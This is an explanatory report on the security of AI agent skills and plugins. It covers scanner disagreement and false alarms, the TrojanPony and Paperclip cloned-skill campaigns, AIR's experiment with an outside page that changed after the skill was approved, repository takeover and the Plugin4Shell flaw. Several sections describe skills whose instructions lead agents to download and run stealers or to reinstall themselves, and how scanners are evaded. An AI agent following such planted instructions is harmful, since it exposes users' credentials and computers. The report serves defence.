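All five scanners in the skills.sh rows of the table checked the same 27,111 skills, so their verdicts on these can be compared directly. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, or 31%. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner, 1,629 by two, 540 by three, 168 by four and 33 by all five.

A user who refused every skill that any scanner flagged would reject nearly a third of this group, or about 1 in 800 if they required all the scanners to agree. Neither figure is an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

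The rate of agreement between two scanners also depends on which one is used as the baseline. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the classifier flagged. Both percentages describe the same overlapping set of skills, and they differ because the classifier flagged about three times as many skills in total.

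ClawHub's scanners agree no better. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, a set of rules for suspicious code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those had only one flag, and 468 had all three. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best pair scored 0.082. Three weeks later, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of 61,990 ClawHub skills, or 38%.

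### Different targets, and real mistakes

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal checks the files for malware, while SkillSpector mostly assesses what the instructions allow an agent to do and whether the author has disclosed it. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review had labeled malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the 25,504 skills that the review had labeled suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector flagged 75.3%.

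A flag also means different things from one scanner to another. One skill on ClawHub copies meeting notes to the user's computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100 because of the access it needs, but ClawHub's review passed it because copying notes is what the skill offers to do. The review labeled another skill malicious for promoting ways around websites' bot checks, though that skill might not harm the person who installs it.

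This explanation is convincing up to a point, but it is also convenient for its authors, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA. They measured whether the scanners agreed, which can't show whether any of them was right. The review that supplied the "malicious" label also had access to the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's close match with that label may partly reflect its influence on the review.

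Xiong and Zhang did compare scanners with human judgement. Two people labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. Depending on the scanner, 51% to 75% of the flagged skills deserved a flag, and the scanner caught 22% to 61% of all the skills that deserved one. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, 24% deserved a flag. The scanners therefore make mistakes as well as looking for different things.

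A flag in that study meant that a person should review the skill, so these numbers are weak evidence about malware. The 180 skills also came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the other 60,000 or so.

### Does the skill fit the project around it?

A scanner that checks only a skill's folder lacks information that would often show whether the skill is malicious. Most skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory are part of a larger project on GitHub, and Holzbauer and colleagues used that project as evidence.

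They started with skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and their own classifier had rated suspicious. This gave 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository. They drew 3,000 at random and managed to download 2,887.

A language model then read part of the skill, the project's introductory page and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill matched the project's subject and code, and whether the project itself looked malicious. The researchers combined these judgments with a score for the repository's age, size, activity and popularity, which made up 30% of the total. The process cost about $24.

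Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged skills (0.52%) were in repositories that also looked malicious. About 72% of the projects at least moderately matched the skill's subject, and 4.2% of the skills had a poor connection to their project overall. Only 5.2% of the projects showed signs of being security tools, so the scanners must have been flagging a much wider range of ordinary software. Repositories with flagged skills resembled a random selection of others in age, size and popularity, so these traits were little help in telling them apart.

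The 0.52% figure applies only to skills that two scanners had both flagged, so it is not the share of all skills that are malicious. A malicious skill that either scanner missed could not be in the sample. The study also did not establish that the other 2,872 skills were harmless, since nobody ran them. The researchers had two people rate some repositories by hand, and these generally looked benign, but the check was small and the raters agreed on how mature a project was in only 5 of 18 cases.

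The second stage also left out ClawHub, which hosts skills itself and so has no surrounding project to compare them with. This is a serious gap because ClawHavoc had hit ClawHub a few weeks earlier.

An attacker can also copy a convincing project and put a malicious skill inside it. The matching documentation and code would probably lead the model to treat the skill as more credible. The model received at most 100 lines from each of the three extra files, so harmful material elsewhere in the project could not have affected its assessment. The study also found 121 skills whose repositories were open to takeover, so even a genuine project does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

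The main conclusion, that most of these flags were false alarms, is still probably right. Liu, Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, confirming only 3.7% of suspect skills as malicious in sandbox tests. Project context seems most useful for deciding which flagged skills a person should read first. Using it to clear skills automatically would give attackers a reason to copy good projects.

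### Why most alarms are false

A scanner can catch nearly every malicious skill and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags. For example, in a hypothetical marketplace of 10,000 skills, 1% are malicious. The scanner detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,980 | 2,070 |
| Passed | 10 | 7,920 | 7,930 |
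| All skills | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 flagged skills, or 4.3%, are malicious. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them produces far more false alarms than there are malicious skills. In general, if a share *p* of skills is malicious, and the scanner flags a share *d* of the malicious skills and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

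The scanner is still informative. A flag raises the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to 4.3%, and a pass lowers it to 10 in 7,930, or about 1 in 800. That helps someone installing a single skill a good deal, even though 22 out of 23 skills the scanner labels "malicious" are not malicious.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few attacks. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports a scanner that caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. In the invented marketplace, 43% of its flags would be correct. On a different benchmark, the scanner caught a slightly higher share of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 7.06% of harmless ones, which would lower the share of correct flags to about 12%. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in their audit, about nine in ten flags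 would be false alarms even with the results from the first test.

A marketplace that adds a second scanner must choose whether to act when both scanners flag a skill or when either one does. Suppose the second scanner has the same error rates as the first in the invented example, and the two make unrelated mistakes. If the marketplace requires both flags, 17% of the skills it acts on are malicious, but it misses 19 malicious skills instead of 10. If it acts on either flag, it misses only one malicious skill but flags 3,564 harmless ones. Requiring agreement is especially risky when scanners look for different things, as they do on ClawHub, because some attacks are visible to only one of them.

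### If attackers test first

The invented example assumes that attackers publish their skills without first testing them against the scanner. If attackers do test and revise them, the scanner catches fewer malicious skills but raises just as many false alarms, because harmless authors have less reason to test and revise theirs.

Suppose attackers test half of the 100 malicious skills against the scanner before publishing them, and all 50 get through. The scanner then catches 45 of the other 50. Only 2.2% of its flags are correct, and about 1 in 145 of the skills it passes is malicious (55 in total), so a pass is much weaker evidence that a skill is safe.

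If every attacker tests first, all 1,980 flags are false alarms and all 100 malicious skills are among the 8,020 that pass. A skill that passes is then slightly more likely to be malicious than a random skill from the whole marketplace (1.25% compared with 1%). Not all real attackers do this, and many of those on ClawHub made little effort to hide. But a detection rate measured on old attacks isn't reliable against people who have access to the scanner.

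### Workloft's 276 findings

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, which runs a fleet of AI agents, tried SkillSpector on its own files in November 2026. Workloft scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, some in use and others only available to install. It left SkillSpector's language model switched off.

The scanner produced 276 findings of high or critical severity. The two read every one and found none malicious. Seven were accurate, such as settings that Workloft keeps broad on purpose and old skills that read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms, set off by things like uninstall instructions, test files and security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block. Nobody reviewed another 5,174 alerts about outside packages bundled with two plugins, and the total excludes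 them.

They then planted ten malicious skills of their own. Workloft's rule, which blocks anything with a high or critical finding, stopped nine. SkillSpector's default verdict, which is based on an overall risk score, would have let four through. But Workloft's rule would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, or 38%. At those error rates, only 2.3% of the flags in the invented marketplace would be correct.

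Ten skills are too few to establish a detection rate, since catching nine of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The testers also wrote the skills, and they admit that one would probably have passed with different wording. The test is better evidence about false alarms because it used a company's real files, though most companies will have a different mix of files.

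### The people who have to act on a flag

Programmers have long dealt with noisy security tools. Over two-thirds of the papers covered by *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of tools that check source code for weaknesses, reported false alarms as a recurring problem. People trust a tool less after spending hours on a problem that turns out not to exist. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes teams that grow sceptical and tired of alerts when they receive too many, with too little information about which ones matter.

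The same could easily happen with skills. If a person needs ten minutes to check a flagged skill, the 2,070 flags in the invented example take 345 hours to check, and 22 of every 23 are false alarms. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may approve the next skill without reading it. If tired reviewers recognise only half of the 90 malicious skills the scanner flagged, the marketplace stops 45 of its 100 malicious skills.

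A reviewer can't decide which skills to check first by counting a scanner's alerts. When Truong-Le and colleagues tested 140 skills, Cisco's scanner without a language model raised an average of 1.8 alerts for harmless skills and 2.1 for malicious ones. Two general-purpose malware tools raised more alerts for harmless skills than for malicious ones, perhaps because their rules match ordinary features of larger programs.

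Developers at Microsoft told researchers that they would accept some misses in return for far fewer false alarms, according to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026). That is reasonable for tools that look for ordinary bugs, but a missed malicious skill can do far more damage. The number of misses can also be very large. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, the Cisco and SkillSpector configurations that wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless skills or fewer caught almost no malicious ones. A text classifier trained for the same study caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

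People will tolerate only so many false alarms, however. *SkillGate* reports that two scanners wrongly flagged 756 and 261 of 1,500 harmless files, and concludes that neither is usable where false alarms interrupt developers' work. The paper presents a competing scanner, but developers who had to check half of their files by hand would probably agree with its conclusion.

False alarms also affect honest authors. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, which its maintainers scan every week. A report from August listed 34 critical findings, 28 of them from three rules that flag skills that read a stored setting and contact a website. Any skill that uses a paid database with an access key does both. The maintainers checked the 33 critical findings in an earlier report and judged all of them to be false alarms. They were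 judging mostly their own work, but they publish the results and ask users to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

Few users can do that, and they seldom have other users' opinions to go by. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. If a scanner flags an optional skill, a user can choose a different one and lose little if the alarm was false. A company that depends on the flagged skill could be harmed by either ignoring the warning or removing the skill, so it needs someone who can read the files.

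Workloft changed how it used SkillSpector over the autumn. In September the scanner flagged 15 of Workloft's 53 skills as ones not to install, and nearly all of them were official plugins. One warning was for text directing the agent to ignore attackers' instructions. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, advised readers never to let such a scanner block anything automatically. By November Workloft was letting SkillSpector block new skills, but treated each block as a request for human review. Its daily scan now raises an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed, so staff don't have to dismiss the same false alarm every morning.

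## TrojanPony: infected copies of popular skills

Most of the skills that scanners flag are harmless, but scanners have also missed a real attack. Starting in July 2026, attackers published working copies of well-known coding skills on GitHub. They advertised these as improved versions, but the copies installed a password stealer on Windows computers. The security company AIR Security disclosed the campaign on 26 November and named it TrojanPony. At the time, one of the copies was on skills.sh, and all three of the site's scanners had passed it.

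### What happened on a victim's computer

AIR Security listed fake copies of nine skills and plugins, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, which is named after a well-known AI researcher. A single GitHub account published the first copies between 26 July and 1 August, according to iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026).

Each copy did the same job as the original but also contained a Windows program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the program ran during installation in some copies and whenever someone used the skill in others. The program made Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, ignore certain folders, and then installed malware called MopsStealer. MopsStealer restarts after a reboot and downloads further parts, including one that steals saved passwords and developers' access keys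 for services such as GitHub.

TrojanPony's victims only had to install or use the skill, whereas people targeted in the main ClawHub campaign at the start of the year usually had to install a supposed extra program by hand.

Deleting the skill does not delete the malware, so AIR Security advises anyone who ran a copy to reinstall Windows. It also advises them to use a different, clean device to change every password and key that was on the computer. Malware still running on the infected computer could steal the new passwords too.

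### What the 487 repositories contained

On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware. Of these, 74 (15%) were not fake skills, though some headlines described all 487 that way.

| What the repositories were | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI, and its copies | 51 |
| Projects of a real developer whose access the attackers had stolen | 20 |
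| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

The 413 skill copies are forks, which are copies of a repository under other GitHub accounts. Forks stay online when the original disappears. The number of forks is a poor guide to the number of victims, because forking a repository doesn't run anything on the user's computer. Some forks may belong to people who liked the skill, and others to accounts the attackers controlled. Bots made the 50 forks of the fake game.

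The 20 hijacked projects all belonged to one developer. The attackers used a stolen access key to add their malware and an automated job that sent the projects' secret keys to a Telegram chat. They also tried to read secrets belonging to the developer's organisation, according to Faisal (2026) in *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills*.

That developer is the only clear victim. The access key may have come from a computer infected by TrojanPony, since MopsStealer steals such keys, but it could also have leaked some other way. Faisal reports that the number of infected computers is unknown. The attack was still a threat when AIR Security published its findings, because at least one of the attackers' server addresses was still active.

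### Why a familiar name, a working skill and stars failed

Anyone can copy a public skill and keep its name. The word "improved" also gave users an innocent explanation for why an account they didn't recognize was offering a familiar skill.

Even a project's history can be fake. In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, Orchid (2026) describes searching Bing for one of their own projects and finding a stranger's copy instead. The copy had the same name, description and record of changes, and it listed Orchid as a contributor. The only difference was a new link to a downloadable archive.

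Attackers have also used copied projects on a larger scale to target people looking for skills. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories in a separate campaign, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or as servers that supply agents with tools. Island's *AgentBaiting* reports that these 800 or so appeared more than 600 times in public AI catalogues, so a catalogue listing is weak evidence that a skill is genuine.

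Trying out a TrojanPony skill was dangerous because the trial itself could run the malware. The skill would then do its job. Trials are a sensible way to find badly written skills, but a successful one here showed only that the original author had written the skill well. A trial in a sandbox with no real passwords would have been much safer, and might have revealed the attempt to change the antivirus settings.

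The attackers' GitHub stars were misleading. Five of their repositories collected 2,482 stars between them and reached GitHub's list of trending projects. One rose from 175 to 567 stars in a week. AIR Security suspects that the attackers bought many of the stars or used stolen accounts, but it has not confirmed this. The suspicion is plausible because Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes another malware operation whose projects had inflated stars, ratings and download counts, probably from networks of fake accounts.

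Genuine stars would not have been much better evidence. People star a project because they like what it does, and an infected copy that works does the same thing as the original. One of the hijacked projects, learning-cmake, had about 3,300 stars, more than the attackers' five repositories combined. It kept those stars after the attackers added malware because stars belong to a project, not to a particular version of its files.

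### Why three passes were weak evidence

Scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk had all passed the copy on skills.sh, a fake version of ponytail. A scanner can read scripts and still be unable to judge a compiled program. Faisal goes further and says these scanners check only a skill's written instructions, not the programs bundled with it. That is probably too broad, since Snyk's scanner has detected malicious code in other skills. Trail of Bits had already shown in June that scanners skip some files. According to Zahn in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Trail of Bits researchers usually needed less than an hour to get past the scanners on skills.sh.

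Checking the malicious files against a database of known malware would not have helped much either. iFynx reports that, as of 26 November, nobody had submitted any version of the main malicious file to VirusTotal.

If all three scanners ignore the same kind of file, an attacker can get past them all by putting the malware there, so the second and third passes add almost no evidence that a skill is safe. They would add much more if the scanners made unrelated mistakes.

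### Cloned skills with 1.7 million recorded installations

In August, the security company Zenity had reported another set of copied skills on skills.sh. The attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July and published the copy under a nearly identical organisation name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* shows that skills.sh was recording installations by 5 July, when the skills were still harmless, exact copies of the originals.

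On 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a password stealer. It searched more than 100 locations for keys to servers, cloud services and databases. The skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day and kept trending throughout July.

The attacker also put the stealer in two packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Outside researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious. PyPI has had years to attract people and programs that watch new uploads, while skill marketplaces are much newer. The skills' popularity evidently did not ensure that anyone would inspect them.

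By 2 August, skills.sh had recorded more than 1.7 million installations of the Paperclip copies. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, is hard to justify from that number because Zenity did not know how many victims there were.

The total of 1.7 million adds up the installations of several related skills, so a person who installed six of them is counted six times. Several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installations each. If most users installed the whole set, the total would reflect roughly 300,000 installations of it. The number of people would be lower still, because the marketplace counts repeat installations by the same user.

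Installing a skill also did not necessarily trigger the theft. Some people, probably a minority, installed the skills before 11 July. After that date, the harmful instructions were in a setup guide that agents opened only when they needed to install or start Paperclip. Users who never asked for that may have lost nothing, and some agents may have refused to follow the instructions. Zenity Labs therefore advises users to check whether the malware ran and, if it did, to treat the computer as compromised.

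The number of victims could still be large. The share of installations in which the malware ran is unknown, but even 1% of 300,000 would be 3,000 cases.

### How GitHub, skills.sh and Socket responded

Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Zahn found TrojanPony's fake ponytail skill still listed on 29 November, three days after AIR Security's public report, with an installation command and all three passes. Zenity had contacted the companies directly, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a marketplace's staff should be able to hide a skill the same day they read a public warning that names it.

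The GitHub account that first published the TrojanPony skills was gone by the time of AIR Security's report, but the 413 forks were still online. To clear up such a campaign, GitHub has to search every repository for the malicious files, including repositories that belong to honest users. Individual developers may also wait longer for help than security companies do. Orchid reported two malicious copies to GitHub and learned roughly six weeks later that it had removed them.

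Socket, whose scanner had passed the fake ponytail skill, published its own investigation of MopsStealer on 7 December. *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026) traced the malware to about seven times as many repositories as AIR Security had counted. Socket counted repositories offering fake software downloads in general, so the difference does not mean that the number of fake skills had grown sevenfold in eleven days.

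Users still have to remove installed copies themselves, and some malicious skills make that difficult. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill Zenity found, which changed the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill after deletion.

### Checks that would have caught the copies

Three fairly simple checks would have stopped most of these attacks, though none of them works in every case.

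| Check | TrojanPony skill copies | Paperclip copies | The developer's 20 hijacked projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the original publisher? | Catches them | Catches them if the user notices the slightly different name | Fails, because the publisher is genuine |
| Do the files match the original? | Catches them | Catches them from 11 July, when the skills changed | Works only against an earlier, clean version |
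| Does it include a compiled program? | Catches them | Fails, because the harmful part was in the instructions | Catches them, but ordinary software often includes programs |

The safest way to check the publisher is to install the skill directly from the original author's website or repository. Someone who finds the skill through a search result or a trending list has to notice if the account is unfamiliar or its name is a few letters off.

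Comparing files takes more work, but a reviewer can use hashes to find the files that differ from the original and read only those. An improved version will also change some files, but better instructions for a coding agent would rarely require a new Windows program. A marketplace could run this comparison automatically whenever a new skill closely resembles an existing one from another publisher.

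Refusing bundled programs is the easiest rule to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a particular program is safe. That decision would have been hard with TrojanPony, because the copies included a genuine program with a valid digital signature alongside the malicious file. A careful user who checked the signature could have been reassured. Trail of Bits has argued that limits on file types hardly restrict honest authors. The rule also has to cover programs that a skill tells the user or agent to download, as happened in ClawHavoc.

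## Skills that changed after they were approved

Attackers published fake Paperclip skills on skills.sh and made them harmful only after many people had installed them, according to The Next Web. A reviewer who read the skills in their first few days on the site would have been right to approve them.

A reviewer sees a skill as it is on one day, but an agent may keep using it for months. In that time, a web page the skill relies on can change, or someone else can gain control of the skill's repository. The agent can also install a different version from the one the reviewer read.

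### Updates that nobody reviews

Many users have no protection against later changes. Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested a prominent skill marketplace that it does not name. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed, and again only once it had become popular. Orca published a harmless skill and changed it after the first scan. Real users then installed the changed version while the marketplace still showed the old, clean result.

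The change only made agents report the computer's name and network address to Orca. Orca logged reports from many different machines but gives no total. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill, after it had spread widely.

People who had installed a skill before it changed were also at risk. The marketplace's update command replaced all of a user's skills with their latest versions. Users couldn't update just one skill, see what had changed or stay on a version they trusted. The installer could also replace one skill with another without warning the user.

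Orca recommends that marketplaces scan skills continuously and show users the changes before an update. More frequent scans would shorten the time people rely on an outdated verdict, though scanners would still miss some changes. Pinning gives firmer protection, but only for the files it covers.

### AIR's experiment with an outside web page

In June 2026 AIR Security, the firm that later disclosed TrojanPony, showed that a skill can become harmful without any change to its files. The skill in its experiment, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR aimed it at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to inspect a skill's files (The Hacker News, 2026).

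*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that, by AIR's own account, the preparation took less than an hour. AIR submitted the skill to a public GitHub collection of 156 skills with around 36,000 stars, and the maintainers added it after a few days. The skill then appeared to be endorsed by the people who had starred the collection, most of whom had never seen it. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.

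Nothing in the skill's folder was malicious, and every scanner AIR tried passed it. But for setup, the skill directed the agent to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine documentation. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a program. Pinning the skill would not have helped, because its files had not changed since the maintainers accepted them.

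The program sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached. It found roughly 26,000, including some on corporate accounts.

### What outsiders could verify

In principle, AIR's count is a better measure than the 1.7 million installations of the Paperclip copies, because it includes only agents that followed the changed page and ran the program.

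But the number comes from AIR alone. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* advises readers to be sceptical, since AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same report. The figure is also high compared with others from 2026. The most downloaded malicious skill that Snyk found on ClawHub had 7,743 downloads, and AIR's count would mean that more than three times as many agents ran its program. Paid advertising could explain the difference, but AIR hasn't published enough data to tell.

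Hoppe looked for public traces of the experiment and separated what he could verify from what AIR reported about itself. On GitHub he found AIR's request to add the skill, the maintainers' review and the skill file. These confirm how the skill entered the collection and that it depended on an outside page, but not how many agents followed that page.

The file was still in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR published its results. Anyone who installed it then was depending on whoever controlled the website. AIR has no obvious reason to harm those users, but the maintainers should have removed a skill that its makers had presented as a demonstration attack.

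AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, a report on a later discovery, says the firm "seized control" of the 26,000 agents in the earlier experiment. AIR demonstrated only that it could get a program to run on those users' computers. That is still serious, because a criminal's program could have read files or reached a company's internal systems, depending on each agent's permissions.

None of these doubts affects the main result. Even if the true number were 260, the experiment would show that reviewers who find nothing wrong in a skill's folder still learn little about a page the skill uses later.

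### How many skills rely on outside pages

Firmis Labs, a security vendor, scanned 40,059 skills and found that 2,104 (about 5%) bring untrusted outside content into the agent's working text. Most of these skills are probably harmless. A skill that summarises news articles, for example, has to read pages that nobody has reviewed.

It matters whether the agent treats the page as information or as instructions. Snyk has separate categories for skills that read untrusted material, such as social media posts, and skills that let an outside address control what the agent does. It rates both as medium risks, so its count of skills with critical problems (13.4%) would not include a skill just because it relied on an outside page for instructions.

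That rating is reasonable for an average skill but too low for one with broad access. The owner of an outside page that can direct the agent has much the same power as the skill's author and can use it at any time after the review. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation already warns that skills which fetch outside content are risky for this reason.

### Storing reviewed copies

The simplest remedy is to copy the outside material into the skill's folder, so that the reviewer and the agent read the same text. If AIR's reviewers had done this while the link still led to Google's documentation, the agents would have kept using the genuine text. Pinning the folder would then have covered the documentation too.

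But copies go out of date. Stitch was a new tool, and a skill that relied on last month's documentation might have failed after Google changed something. Hoppe observes that an honest author would also have had good reason to send the agent to the current version. Someone has to refresh the copy periodically and read what has changed, which may take a few minutes a month for a page of setup instructions.

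Software that a skill installs also needs its own pin, so the agent doesn't have to check a web page to find out what to install.

Some material can't be copied in advance. A skill that reports exchange rates needs current ones, so its agent must be allowed to fetch them. A sandbox can restrict the agent to the one address that supplies the rates and prevent it from installing anything. That address could still supply a false rate, but it could not easily lead the agent to send the user's files to a stranger.

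Limits on addresses would have stopped AIR's skill if the reviewer had allowed only Google's own site, but not if the reviewer had allowed every address in the skill. Hoppe thinks that someone who doesn't know where Stitch is hosted had no chance of noticing the problem. That is true of most users in the middle of a task, but a reviewer can look up the official address and compare. This check should be routine for any link that leads to setup instructions.

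Hoppe advises users to write their own skills. This is often practical when a skill is a page of plain instructions, and it removes the need to trust an unknown author. But a homemade skill can also link to outside documentation that later changes, so users still have to trust those pages.

### Repositories that change hands

A skill's files can also change because someone else gains control of them. If the owner of a repository listed on skills.sh or SkillsDirectory gives up or renames their GitHub account, another person may be able to claim the old name and supply different files at the same address. GitHub retires the names of heavily downloaded repositories to prevent this, but it does not protect less popular ones this way.

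In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to takeover. Five of the repositories supplied 77 skills listed on skills.sh, roughly 1 in 1,000 of those they indexed there. The other two supplied 44 skills listed on SkillsDirectory, roughly 1 in 750 of those they indexed there.

An attacker could have taken over any of the seven repositories, but the researchers did not report that one had. They registered the abandoned account names themselves to keep attackers out. The true number of exposed skills was probably higher, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. Testing every repository was impractical because GitHub accounts have to be registered by hand.

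Most of the exposed skills had few users. The median on skills.sh was 25 downloads, though one skill had 2,032. An attacker who took over that skill would have inherited its name, download count and place in the marketplace, so new users would have had little reason to suspect a change. Existing users could have received the new files with their next update.

AIR's Plugin4Shell report gives a much larger number, saying that 925 skills already in use were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Most likely, AIR's researchers took over the skills as a demonstration, or established that they could. The quoted wording describes actual takeovers, but the passage does not say who carried them out, and it presents the 925 skills as something AIR had shown, directly after describing the firm's own harmless experiment.

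The 134,000 is therefore best treated as the number of agents a criminal could have reached, not the number of victims. It averages about 145 agents per skill. AIR's count of 925 skills does not necessarily contradict the academic study's count of 121, since the number of public skills grew rapidly after March and the two teams may have searched different collections.

A search for abandoned accounts would not find projects that attackers enter with stolen access. ThreatRoundup reports 20 genuine repositories that attackers entered this way in the TrojanPony campaign. These repositories kept the same owners after the attack.

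### What changes when the marketplace hosts the files

ClawHub hosts its own copies of skills, so someone who claims the name of an author's abandoned GitHub repository can't change them. Holzbauer and colleagues reported the problem to the affected marketplaces and recommended that they distribute files directly, as ClawHub does.

SkillsDirectory offered downloads from its own website, but its command-line tool still tried to fetch skills from GitHub. People who used the tool missed the protection the website could have given them. A marketplace that stores safe copies needs to use them for every installation method.

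Hosting does not help much if an attacker steals an author's login, because the attacker can upload a new version under the author's name. It also did not keep openly malicious skills off ClawHub in January. To limit the damage from a stolen login, the marketplace has to keep each published version unchanged and screen every upload as a new skill. Users who had pinned a version would then keep their existing files even if the attacker uploaded a new one.

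Digital signatures could add another check, but skills do not currently have them, according to the security company HiddenLayer. An author would sign a skill with a private key, and the agent would use the matching public key to confirm that the author's key produced the signature. This would prevent a stranger who claimed an abandoned account from signing an update as the original author, but it would not stop a thief who had copied the author's private key. Malware such as MopsStealer searches developers' computers for secrets of this kind.

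### Plugin4Shell: a pin without a check

Plugins are installable packages that can contain skills along with other components. Companies that pin plugins to reviewed versions have a stronger defence against a change of owner. In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in this defence, which it named Plugin4Shell. The flaw affected all four coding agents AIR examined: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

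Most plugins are in repositories managed by Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a project and identifies each one by a 40-character hash. A marketplace's catalogue can record where a plugin is stored and the hash of the version that somebody reviewed. The agent is then supposed to install only that version, even if the repository has changed since.

For example, a reviewer approves version A of a plugin, and the catalogue records A's hash. If the plugin's owner later adds versions B and C, an agent that uses the recorded hash should still install A. With Plugin4Shell, someone who controlled the repository could send the agent C when it requested A. The agent would then report that it had installed A.

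The agents requested the correct version but did not check what they received. The fix is to compare the hash of the version that arrived with the one in the catalogue and stop the installation if they differ. According to Constantin (2026) in *Plugin4Shell*, this takes a single line of code.

To exploit Plugin4Shell, an attacker first needed control of the plugin's repository, whether as its author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned project. This makes it less dangerous than a flaw anyone could use against any plugin. But the pin failed to protect against a takeover by a new owner, which is one of the main things it should protect against.

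AIR describes the attack as needing no action by the victim. Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that malicious code can arrive without a click if automatic updates are on. The victim must already have installed the plugin. AIR's headline also refers to millions of affected agents. That figure is an estimate of how many people use the vulnerable products and does not mean that attackers had reached them.

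Holzbauer and colleagues had described the risk of repository takeover in May, so AIR's claim that this was the first supply-chain vulnerability (a weakness in how software reaches its users) for AI agents is too strong. The flaw is still unusual because it affected organisations that had reviewed their plugins and pinned them correctly.

A marketplace can't fully fix this for its users, because the agent on the user's computer turns the pin into an installed version. According to AIR, marketplaces could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain hosting services. That would exclude services the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI.

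### The four agents after disclosure

AIR found the flaw in May, told the four companies in June, and published its report on 17 September. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public information on 27 September.

| Agent | First fixed version | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Fixed in a release dated 16 June |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; AIR verified the repair on 12 August |
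| GitHub Copilot | None | No fix reported, and no sign of one in the public list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None | Google is retiring it for most users and will not repair it |

Claude Code and Codex users should have at least the version shown. In June, Google moved consumers from Gemini CLI to a newer product, Antigravity CLI, and anyone still using plugins with Gemini CLI should switch. Copilot may have received a fix since late September, but before relying on a pin, its users should look for a statement that the agent now verifies pinned plugins.

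Until they have such a statement, Copilot users can reduce the risk by turning off automatic plugin updates and removing plugins they don't need. A company can also copy an approved plugin into its own repository and install it from there, so that the original owner can no longer change what the agent receives. The check would still be missing, but an attacker would have to break into the company's repository to exploit that.

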